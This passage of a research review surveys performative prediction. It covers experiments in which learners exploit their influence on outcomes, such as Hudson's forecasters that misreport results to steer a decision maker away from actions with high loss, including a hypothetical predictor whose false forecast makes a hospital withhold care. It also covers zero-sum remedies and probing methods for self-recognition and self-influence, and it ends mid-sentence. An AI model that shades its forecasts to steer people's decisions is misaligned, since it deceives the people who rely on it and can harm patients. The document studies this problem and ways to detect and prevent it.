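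Krueger and colleagues compared a learner trained by ordinary gradient descent with the same learner inside population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, but those in large populations often failed it, even though accuracy was measured in the same way. A large population is more likely to include an outlier that happens to exploit the effect, and copying then spreads that outlier's predictions.

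The learner in this test consists of two adjustable numbers, which are its two predictions. It has no inputs or hidden layers, so it has nowhere to store a representation of its influence. It can still learn to make the predictions that exploit that influence.

### Playing against one's own past

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

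| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set up the agents to learn only from the current reward, so an agent that worked as intended would defect. Cooperation would mean that the long-term incentive had been revealed to the agent.

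A simple policy-gradient learner passed this test. But agents often learned to cooperate when they were trained with population-based training, using large populations and short intervals. One reason is that selection after several rounds favours agents whose earlier moves have left them better off. Agents also learned to cooperate when selection came after every round, though, so this could not be the whole explanation.

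Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was also responding to a correlation between cooperating and getting good rewards, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. If one agent in a population of cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the training method copies it. In the next round, its earlier defection lowers its reward to −1/2, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking.

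Further experiments tested the two explanations separately. The first replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised total reward over an interval, and agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second isolated the correlation by using Q-learning without an outer learner, again counting only the current reward. Ten of 30 runs settled on cooperating most of the time. These failures occurred only when the agent was given one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting and began as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

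The Q-learning runs are a rare case where a learner's whole internal state is easy to read. It contains an average reward for each move. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent mostly repeats its previous move, so each average mixes the effects of the current and previous moves. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07, so defecting no longer looked better. Neither average encodes a move's effect on the next round. The agent behaves as if it were acting to increase future rewards because its estimates of immediate reward are misleading.

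### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices its current score to make the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time.

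It failed in a more complicated environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the site used those predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article increased that user type's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more loyal to the site. The network's predictions therefore changed its audience under any training method, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase the change.

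Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. Better predictions alone might explain some of the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They concluded that only fairly strong predictors could take advantage of the effect.

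Context swapping had little effect on the change under population-based training and slowed learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the simulated audiences become less alike over time, so a prediction that suits one may be wrong for another. Real audiences would presumably do the same, so this failure is more worrying than the successes in the simple tests are reassuring.

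### Predictors that learn to steer a decision

In Hudson's work, as in the original bank example, forecasts influence outcomes through people's reactions to them. In the intensive care example, where no forecast can be correct, training by gradient descent would never settle, because the forecast would keep moving back and forth across the 70% threshold for extra care. A score-maximising predictor would report exactly 70%. Without extra care, the patient has a 90% chance of dying, and 70% is the closest forecast to this that does not trigger extra care.

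Conditional forecasts are as open to manipulation here as in the bank example. If the predictor honestly reports a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it, the hospital gives the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the predictor instead claims that the care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the hospital withholds it and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

The experiments use a larger version of this problem, with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplies the true probability of each outcome for each action. The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and is more likely to take actions whose forecasts better match them. A second network learns to forecast the outcome of every action, but its score depends only on its forecast for the action the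 decision maker takes.

If D is the probability that the decision maker takes an action and L is the expected loss on the forecast for it, the network's overall expected loss is

D₁L₁ + D₂L₂ + … + D₈L₈.

A small adjustment to the network can reduce this total by making the forecasts more accurate, which lowers the Ls, or by changing the Ds so that the decision maker avoids actions with high losses. Ordinary training would ignore the second effect. Hudson made the predictors performative by including it, calculating the gradient through the decision maker's choice as well as through the forecasts.

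In the first experiment, Hudson compared this training with two kinds of zero-sum training, in which a network's score is its accuracy minus a rival's. In the "exact" version, the rival is a frozen copy that makes identical forecasts. The other version uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, to produce two slightly different forecasts. Training then improves each forecast while holding the other fixed. All the networks used dropout, so it could not explain the differences between them.

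Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the point where this accuracy began to fall. Under both kinds of zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences between zero-sum and ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

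The problem was self-reinforcing. When the forecast for an action was poor, training pushed the network to take that action less often and discouraged corrections that would have made it more attractive. Checking only the forecasts for actions that were taken would have made the worst networks look like the best.

The exact version works because zero-sum scoring replaces each L in the equation with the difference between the network's loss and its rival's. If the two forecasts are identical, every difference is zero, so the network gains nothing by changing the Ds. It can still gain by becoming more accurate than its frozen copy.

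### Removing the incentive is slower

The second experiment started with networks that had already become performative. Hudson trained some of them with the two zero-sum methods. For others, Hudson left the decision maker's choice out of the training calculation, so that training could no longer reward forecasts for their effect on that choice. Treutlein and Hudson call this a stop-gradient in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They caution that even if a stop-gradient sets the right incentive on the training examples, a network may behave differently when it generalises.

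Exact zero-sum training and simple removal gave similar results, as the equation would suggest, because both eliminate the reward for changing the Ds. Training with two distinct forecasts removed the manipulation faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and better results for the decision maker.

A likely reason for the slow recovery is that false forecasts discourage the actions that would show they are wrong. Suppose a network has learned to predict terrible results for a good action. After the incentive is removed, the decision maker still rarely takes that action, so training rarely corrects the forecast. The network can therefore keep misleading people long after it stops being rewarded for it.

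Hudson speculates that slightly different forecasts help because the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the neglected action. An earlier version of the paper suggested instead that they help because the decision maker tries a wider range of actions during training. The advantage is also less certain than the other findings, because the difference between using two distinct forecasts and simply removing the incentive was statistically significant, but the difference between using two distinct forecasts and exact zero-sum training was not.

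The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule to the Brier score, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the networks on historical data. They also held when the decision maker averaged the forecasts or considered only the better half of the actions. All of these variations used the same toy environment. Because Hudson deliberately included the effect on the decision maker in the training calculation, the experiments don't measure how often ordinary training would produce such predictors.

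### Language models trained to forecast

Language models now learn to forecast by reinforcement learning, so they might show the same behaviour. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents to search for information and give probabilities, mainly using the Brier score as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best-calibrated probabilities. The choice of rule therefore affects what a model learns, even though all proper scoring rules reward honesty in theory.

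Both studies used questions whose answers were already settled, so the models had no incentive, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, to influence outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) justifies such rewards by the usual guarantee that proper scoring rules favour honesty. That guarantee holds for settled questions but not for forecasts that people act on.

A short search found no language model trained to forecast in a setting where its forecasts changed the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news stories and notes that nobody had tested it with real money. Trading is one way such a model could start to move the prices it forecasts.

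If developers did train a model on live questions, its incentive to influence outcomes would depend partly on how they calculated the reward. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method, samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Xu et al. list it among the methods researchers have used to train forecasters. Suppose the developers publish one of the sampled forecasts and score the whole group on the outcome that follows. If the published forecast makes the outcome more predictable, the other answers benefit too. Subtracting the group's average is the same calculation as zero-sum scoring, apart from a constant factor and before any rescaling.

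Hudson proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee honest forecasts for the action a decision maker prefers, and concluded that a zero-sum incentive was unlikely to arise by accident. A popular training method may unintentionally come close to creating one, but only if all the answers in a group share one outcome. If each forecast went to a different customer and had its own outcome, a forecast that made its customer more predictable would beat the others, so the reward would again favour influence. This follows from the arithmetic, but it would take an experiment to show how much it matters in practice.

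Extreme forecasts would be poor evidence that a language model had learned to exploit its influence on outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained for long enough on settled questions can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. It interprets this as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests remedies such as ending training early. A score-maximising predictor might also give extreme forecasts because they influence outcomes in ways that improve its score. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to compare the same model's forecasts with and without readers who respond to them.

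### What the networks might have learned

In the experiments designed so that predictions affected outcomes, changing the training procedure was enough to change whether learners exploited their influence. Krueger and colleagues added selection between learners without changing the accuracy measure. Hudson kept the same toy world but changed which effects of a forecast could earn a reward. Developers therefore can't tell from the accuracy measure alone whether a predictor will exploit its influence.

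None of these experiments, as reported in the papers' main text, examined a network's activations. Armstrong and O'Rorke measured squared error. Krueger and colleagues measured behaviour, changes in the simulated audience, and the averages that Q-learning stored. Hudson measured accuracy and how well the decision maker did.

The simplest learners had no internal representations to find, but the predictors that learned to steer a decision may have represented their own influence. The program that trained them contained the decision maker's rule and used it to calculate how each forecast would affect the choice. The network received only the resulting adjustments. It might have learned to compute which action the decision maker would take after each possible forecast, which would be a self-influence representation. But if the decision maker's preferences stayed the same throughout training,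 the network could have produced the same accuracy curves by learning to make certain actions look bad in certain situations, without encoding anything about how decisions are made.

The results of the successful remedies are just as ambiguous. A network whose forecasts became honest under zero-sum training may have lost its representation of how forecasts sway the decision maker, may still have it but no longer use it, or may never have had it. If the network still has the representation, a later change in the reward might quickly bring the manipulation back, and measuring accuracy would not reveal this risk in advance.

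## Probing for authorship, own actions and own effects

An experimenter has to decide what to look for before probing a forecasting network. The network could encode several facts about itself and its output, and only one of them concerns its influence on the outcome.

| What a probe might read | Example in a model that forecasts bank failures |
|---|---|
| Authorship | The model wrote the forecast of 0.6 that appears earlier in its context |
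| Upcoming output | The model is about to report 0.6 |
| Own action | Deposits fell this morning because of the model's last forecast |
| Own effect | Printing 0.6 instead of 0.3 will raise the chance of failure by 15 points |

Among representations of authorship, own actions and own effects, only the last represents self-influence. A model could recognise its past forecasts and anticipate its next one even if nobody ever read them. Tracking its own actions comes closer because it involves cause and effect, but a model that can tell why deposits fell this morning has only identified the cause of a change that has already reached its input. To represent its own effect, it must represent how a future outcome depends on its forecast, including what would happen under forecasts it never gives.

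Boeken and colleagues write this dependence as P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the outcome Y if someone sets the forecast to F. A probe for a model's own effect would have to decode how this probability changes with F.

A search found no published study that trains a probe to read this variable from a forecasting model, but the search was too brief to show that none exists. The field's aims may partly explain the gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on performative prediction as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about, and researchers can pursue that without examining a network's internals. The closest evidence concerns the other three variables and comes mostly from models that were not forecasting.

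### Recognising one's own text

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether a small open language model could recognise its own writing. The model summarised articles and continued passages. Later it saw one text at a time and answered whether it had written that text. The model succeeded when it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's text on the same material, so guessing would score 50%.

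The post-trained chat model scored 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8% on three datasets. Its 52.3% on the fourth was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. The chat model beat chance on all four datasets when the two texts appeared side by side. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style during post-training, from experience with its own outputs.

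They also checked simpler explanations. The model's texts were often longer than the human ones, and it used length as a clue. After they trimmed the texts to equal length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones but lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other AI models' texts. Another possible clue was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. The model's own texts had lower perplexity, but its answers hardly followed perplexity and would usually have been more accurate if they had.

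To find where the judgement happened, Ackerman and Panickssery took cases that the chat model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations for human texts from those for its own. At layer 16, the resulting direction was more active on the model's own texts than on human ones. The same was true in the base model, but only in the chat model did the activity correlate, weakly, with the answers. The base model therefore carried some of the relevant information without using it to answer. (They also steered the chat model's answers with this direction.)

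The texts that most activated the direction were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technically complex. So the direction seems to track the style that post-training encourages and whatever links that style to a claim of authorship.

The later *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) read authorship from activations much more accurately. The researchers used 8,192 BBC news articles with human summaries, and had each of four small models write its own one- or two-sentence summaries. They ran the texts back through the model, averaged the activations at a middle layer and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from the human ones. They measured the chance that the classifier scores a random summary by the model higher than a random human one, which is 50% for guessing.

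The classifier scored between 98.6% and 99.99% when given only the summaries, without the prompt. A baseline that used only perplexity scored between 32% and 52%. Classifiers trained on some kinds of news also worked on others, so they had not simply learned the topics.

A probe can find much that a model doesn't report. Ackerman and Panickssery's chat model scored 61.0% on its own BBC summaries, while Ardoin and colleagues' probe scored 99.16% on a very similar measure, with a slightly later model of the same family and size. But the probe's task was easier in one respect, because it only had to separate a model's text from human text. It may therefore have detected machine writing in general. Ackerman and Panickssery's results with trimmed texts suggest that this is a real possibility, since their model had trouble telling its own writing from other models'.

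Researchers still disagree about whether models recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) contrasts the positive results with those of Bai and colleagues (2025), who tested ten models and found that they rarely did better than chance.

Even perfect recognition of its own style would be little help to a forecasting model, because a forecast of 0.6 has no style. The model would have to infer from the layout of the conversation that the number was its own. It might also detect a prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in its reply. Both abilities concern who wrote the text, not what effect a forecast has on, for example, depositors.

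### Preparing for later words

Probes can often decode what a language model is about to write. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, whose probes decoded a reasoning model's final answer from its activations well before the answer appeared in the text. A probe could presumably also decode a forecast before the model writes it.

Activations at one word can carry information about later words even if the model isn't planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for this information. In "pre-caching", the model computes something to help with later words, though it is useless for the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what the current word needs, and this happens to help with later words too.

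Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts a network's computation at earlier words partly to reduce its loss on later ones. Wu and colleagues trained networks without this part of the adjustment, a method they call myopic training. If a network trained this way does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one relies on pre-caching.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards computing values before they are needed. At each step, the network receives a random number x and a switch. It must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. The network never needs sin(10x) for the current number at the current step, but computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once.

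When the switch was on only 1% of the time, the ordinary network still learned to compute these sines in advance, even though about nine in ten would never be needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopically trained network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, both ways. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current word had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network still benefited greatly from earlier words. Most of the preparation in GPT-2 therefore seems to be breadcrumbs. The advantage of ordinary training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching.

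Pre-caching prepares for future words but does not affect them during training, because the training text already exists. A network can learn to prepare for a word it expects without representing any influence over that word, just as a person can take an umbrella because rain is forecast without representing any influence over the weather.

For the same reason, pre-caching is compatible with the kind of myopia that Hubinger and colleagues assume in base models. This myopia rules out making later text easier to predict, but it allows a model to prepare for predicting that text.

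*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models encode future events in stories, adds that a model may encode information about the future only because the current prediction needs it. It cites Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard for planning, under which changing the model's internal state must affect both the later target and the words that lead up to it. A model could meet even this standard when writing a rhyme without representing how readers would respond to the poem.

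### Predicting one's own answers

A model that can predict how depositors would respond to every possible forecast cannot predict what will happen to the bank unless it has some estimate of which forecast it will give. It could find a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once depositors respond to it, which would determine the forecast and the outcome together. Otherwise, it needs to predict its own output before it can predict that output's effect.

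*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability by asking models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. A typical question was what the second character of the model's answer would be if it were asked to complete a certain sentence. The model had to respond without writing out any reasoning. Before training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

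To check whether training on those examples had only taught the model facts about its behaviour that anyone could learn, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o likewise predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

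Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no questions about itself in the training data. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a description of itself. They suggest that models may simulate their answer internally and then identify the property they were asked about, but they did not look for this process in the activations.

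However, models could not predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They could learn to predict whether they would abandon an answer when challenged, but no better than another model could. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. A probability is a short answer, so a forecasting model should be able to predict its own more easily than a review, but this may not hold if it reasons for several pages first.

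Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, on average across the tasks (p = 0.021). The tasks included naming the word that would appear at a given position, up to the tenth, in the model's response.

Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict, without reasoning, what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were. This ability would be useful to a forecaster that reasons before it answers. However, asking about its later decision may just prompt the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. They found that such questions spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely across the text, which fits that explanation at least as well as it fits self-knowledge.

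Blandfort and Pawar reached a more negative conclusion about a different kind of self-prediction. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often 12 models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a company's rules. The models then predicted their own rates for different situations. When the models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

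When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Most of what looked like self-knowledge was knowledge of AI assistants. The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

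Binder and colleagues asked about single answers, so these results do not directly contradict theirs. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can read off the answer it is about to give because the computation that produces the answer is already running. No single computation contains how often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on records of its behaviour changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

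A forecaster falls between these cases. It needs to anticipate only one number, but it may also need to know how it would forecast under conditions it hasn't seen. If most AI models would report about 0.6 for a bank, a model could predict what happens to the bank quite well by assuming that readers will see a typical AI forecast. Its answer would look as though it had accounted for its own influence, even if it had never connected the forecast readers see with its own output.

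### Telling one's own actions from other changes

The closest evidence about cause and effect comes from a very small network. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict four noisy, wave-like signals. The network read its input step by step and carried forward a state of 192 numbers. At each step, it could also take an action that was added to one of the signals, so it caused some of the changes it had to predict.

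Ye compared two versions of a network. In the causal version, the network's state determined the action. In the control, random noise with the same average, variance and smoothness over time replaced the action. Ye then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The causal network recovered to 74.8% of its baseline accuracy and the control to 57.2%.

Ye interprets the difference as a sign that the causal network had implicitly learned which changes it caused. But the difference was in prediction accuracy, and nobody had yet decoded anything from the network's state. An action computed from that state is also easier to predict from it than random noise is, even if the noise has matching statistics. The causal network might therefore have learned a more regular signal without separating its own effects from other changes.

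Other experiments tested whether a classifier could tell from the network's state whether it was acting. In one, the network alternated between acting and quiet periods, and extra training pushed its state to encode which period it was in. The classifier reached 95.3% accuracy in the causal version and 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed the extra training and ran both versions for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the causal version but fell to 53.9%, close to chance, in the control.

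Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own acting only if doing so helps prediction. The result behind this conclusion is the study's best evidence for a readable state, but Ye's explanation is incomplete. Ye froze all the parameters during the final 5,000 steps, so the network could not have unlearned anything in that time. The control's accuracy may have fallen because its classifier had fitted something particular to the training period.

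The result was much weaker once the action had stopped. Ye tested whether a probe could tell from the network's state that it had acted within the last 50 steps. Even with training that encouraged the network to encode this, the probe found only 12.3% of such moments. Making the action stronger added 1.9 points, and a more complicated probe did worse than a linear one. The network accounted for its actions in its predictions, but its state held almost no readable record of them, a mismatch Ye calls the encoding gap.

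Ye then gave the network an extra input, a running average of the size of its recent actions. The probe now detected 56.5% of the moments after an action. But the average stays high for a while after the network acts, so this input alone is almost enough to identify those moments. The probe may have been reading a copy of the input, much as a probe can find the words "front page" in the activations because they were in the prompt.

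Ye also proposes a measure called agency gain, which is the difference in error between a predictor that receives the network's action as an input and one that doesn't. Researchers could apply it to bank failures by using forecasts in place of actions. A large gain would show that forecasts carry information about outcomes, but not that any network represents this relationship. In Ye's experiments, the predictor that received the action had 98.8% less error even while the actions were random and the network had not yet learned to choose them.

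These results come from one author and a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and most of the figures come from a single training run. The setting also differs from performative prediction, where the prediction itself is the action that influences the outcome. Ye's network predicts and acts separately, so its predictions do not affect the signal. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a network's predictions can account for its own actions even when a probe finds no clear record of those actions. A forecaster could likewise account for its influence in a form that simple probes miss.

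### Controls for a probe of own effect

Suppose an experimenter builds a probe to test whether a language model that forecasts bank failures represents its own effect on them. She labels each prompt with the slope of the response function, which measures how strongly the outcome depends on the model's forecast. Even if the probe predicts the slopes accurately, she would still have to rule out several simpler explanations for its accuracy.

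The probe might be detecting the forecast the model is about to give. In the original bank example, stronger reactions from readers raise the fixed point, so a self-consistent predictor gives higher forecasts where its influence is greater. The experimenter can break this link by having readers react only to the gap between the printed forecast and 0.4, the chance of failure if nobody sees a forecast. If they react strongly, the true chance after a forecast of p is 0.4 + 0.5(p − 0.4). If they react weakly, it is 0.4 + 0.2(p − 0.4). Blind and self-consistent predictors would report 0.4 in both cases, so a probe that distinguishes the cases must be detecting something other than the forecast. A score-maximising predictor using the Brier score would report 0 in the strong case and about 0.37 in the weak one, so the experimenter should also check that the model's forecasts stayed the same.

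The probe might also respond to any influential forecast, whoever made it. To test this, the experimenter can write two prompts in which the model and a rival both forecast the same bank's failure. In the first, the newspaper prints the model's forecast and withholds the rival's, and in the second it does the reverse. The wording and the readers' reactions are otherwise identical. The slope for the model's own forecast is 0.5 in the first prompt and zero in the second. A probe that only detects that a frightening forecast will be printed will give the same reading for both. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general is a similar control, and most of the apparent self-knowledge in their study failed that test.

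A probe could still pass the test by detecting the word "your" near "front page". To control for this, the experimenter trains the same kind of classifier on the words of the prompt, without the network's activations, and credits the network only with the probe's performance above this baseline. If the prompt states how strongly readers react, the baseline can predict the reaction from the words alone. It's better to give facts from which the model has to infer the reaction, such as whether the bank's deposits are insured.

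Testing in a new domain makes it even harder for a probe to pass by matching words. A probe trained on banks, for example, can be tested on hospital readmissions, where a forecast can help prevent the outcome it predicts. If the probe detects the direction of a forecast's effect, it should give a negative slope there. One that has learned to recognise financial panic instead would probably fail.

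The network might still encode only the quantities needed to compute the target, with the probe combining them. Wu and colleagues guarded against this in their artificial task by choosing a target that the probe could not compute itself. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x, so the network must have computed the sine that their probe found.

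The matched bank prompts allow a similar check. The slope for the model's own forecast depends jointly on how strongly readers react and whether they see the model's forecast or the rival's. If the network encodes these facts only separately, a linear probe's output will rise by the same amount with stronger reactions whichever forecast the newspaper prints. If the network has combined them, the output can rise with stronger reactions when the newspaper prints the model's forecast and stay flat when it prints the rival's. The experimenter should repeat this on an untrained copy of the network, because even random layers mix their inputs to some extent.

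Jin and Rinard (2024) give a more general method in *Latent Causal Probing*. They studied a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed the starting grid, the final grid and the commands, but never the grids in between. A probe that recovers the intermediate grids might be reading what the model computed, or it might be computing them itself from the commands.

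To separate these, Jin and Rinard propose labelling the same texts a second time, using different rules for what the commands do, and training another probe on the new labels. The language model learned only from the true rules. If the probe for the true grids is more accurate, and the alternative rules are no harder for a probe to read, the difference must come from what the model learned. This method requires training a second probe but not retraining the language model. Jin and Rinard report that their model had learned to represent the hidden grids.

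For banks, the alternative could be a world in which depositors panic because of the colour of the bank's logo instead of a lack of deposit insurance. Every prompt would mention the logo's colour and whether deposits are insured, and the experimenter would label each prompt once under each rule. If probes learned the two sets of labels equally well, the original probe's success would be weak evidence that the model represents how depositors behave. If probes did better on the true rule, the experimenter would still need to check that they could decode insurance and logo colour equally well when tested on each separately. Otherwise, the result might only show that the model encodes insurance more clearly than logo colour.

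## Changing internal states to test whether they are used

Even if a probe passed all these controls, the model's forecasts might not depend on the information the probe detected. Researchers have tested whether language models use information in their internal states by changing those states. These tests have mainly concerned information about which text a model wrote.

Such information could be useful because every text generator's output affects its own later predictions, even if nobody reads the text. A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one of them, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step.

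### Mistaking an action for evidence

A base model learns from text that people wrote, and each word is evidence about what the writer knew. When the model generates text, its own tokens arrive through the same input, but they aren't new evidence about the world. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the error a model makes if it treats both kinds of token alike. For example, a restaurant's chatbot might guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treat that guess as evidence that they are.

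Their worked example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there:

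P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now suppose the model takes the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it applies the same calculation to its own choice, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is still one half, because the model was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was:

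P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The "do" marks an action, which carries no information about its own causes, but the model can still learn from the action's results. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in box 2. The problem also disappears if the model has access to what the expert saw, or to enough clues to work it out.

The same mistake is possible with bank forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's old analyst read each bank's accounts and printed 0.9 for weak banks and 0.1 for sound ones. A language model learns from the archive, which doesn't include the accounts, and then writes 0.9 for a new bank. If it treats that number as evidence, it infers that the accounts are weak, although it had no access to them. If it treats the number as an action, its estimate of the accounts' strength stays the same, but it should predict that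 depositors will read the forecast and react.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If choosing a box somehow put the prize inside it, the model's certainty after choosing would be justified. A forecast about a bank can't change accounts that already exist, but it can influence what depositors do after reading it, so the model has to treat the accounts and the depositors' decisions differently.

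An experimenter therefore cannot conclude that a model represents its influence just because it gives a higher estimate of the bank's chance of failing after writing a gloomy forecast. The model would also give a higher estimate if it had mistaken its own forecast for news about the bank's accounts. Asking it about the accounts as well would expose this mistake.

Bengio and colleagues require their proposed predictor to treat its own predictions as interventions. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, which would help isolate the effect of the predictor's output.

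### How models react to their own text

To treat its own tokens as actions, a model needs some way to distinguish them from everybody else's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this distinction in how confident models are about the next token. They measured confidence by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability the model gives each one. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more tokens.

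The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. This comparison is rough, because chat replies may be easier to predict no matter who writes them. In a better-controlled experiment, five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions and Llama read all the answers. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, and fell further when the answers appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation instead of the user's. When the base version of Llama read the same texts, its entropy was barely lower on the ones its post-trained version had written.

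G. and Lindsey repeated the experiment with each model as the reader, to test whether Llama's answers were just the most predictable of the five. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The entropy gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest, at 0.1 to 0.4, in those with about 70 billion.

They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The base version showed no gap even on text it had generated itself. The first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example replies, produced a gap only in the assistant's part of the conversation. The next stage taught the model to prefer some replies to others, and the gap spread to text outside that part. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

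The first two training stages did not use replies the model had just generated. This complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's conclusion that a chat model learns its style from experience with its own outputs. G. and Lindsey suggest that how developers select the training replies, or the fact that they train the model only on the assistant's words, may matter more.

Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it had given a high probability, so the text rarely surprises it. The surprise of a token, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. To measure how surprise affects confidence, the researchers kept the preceding text fixed, added one token of their choosing and recorded the new entropy. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

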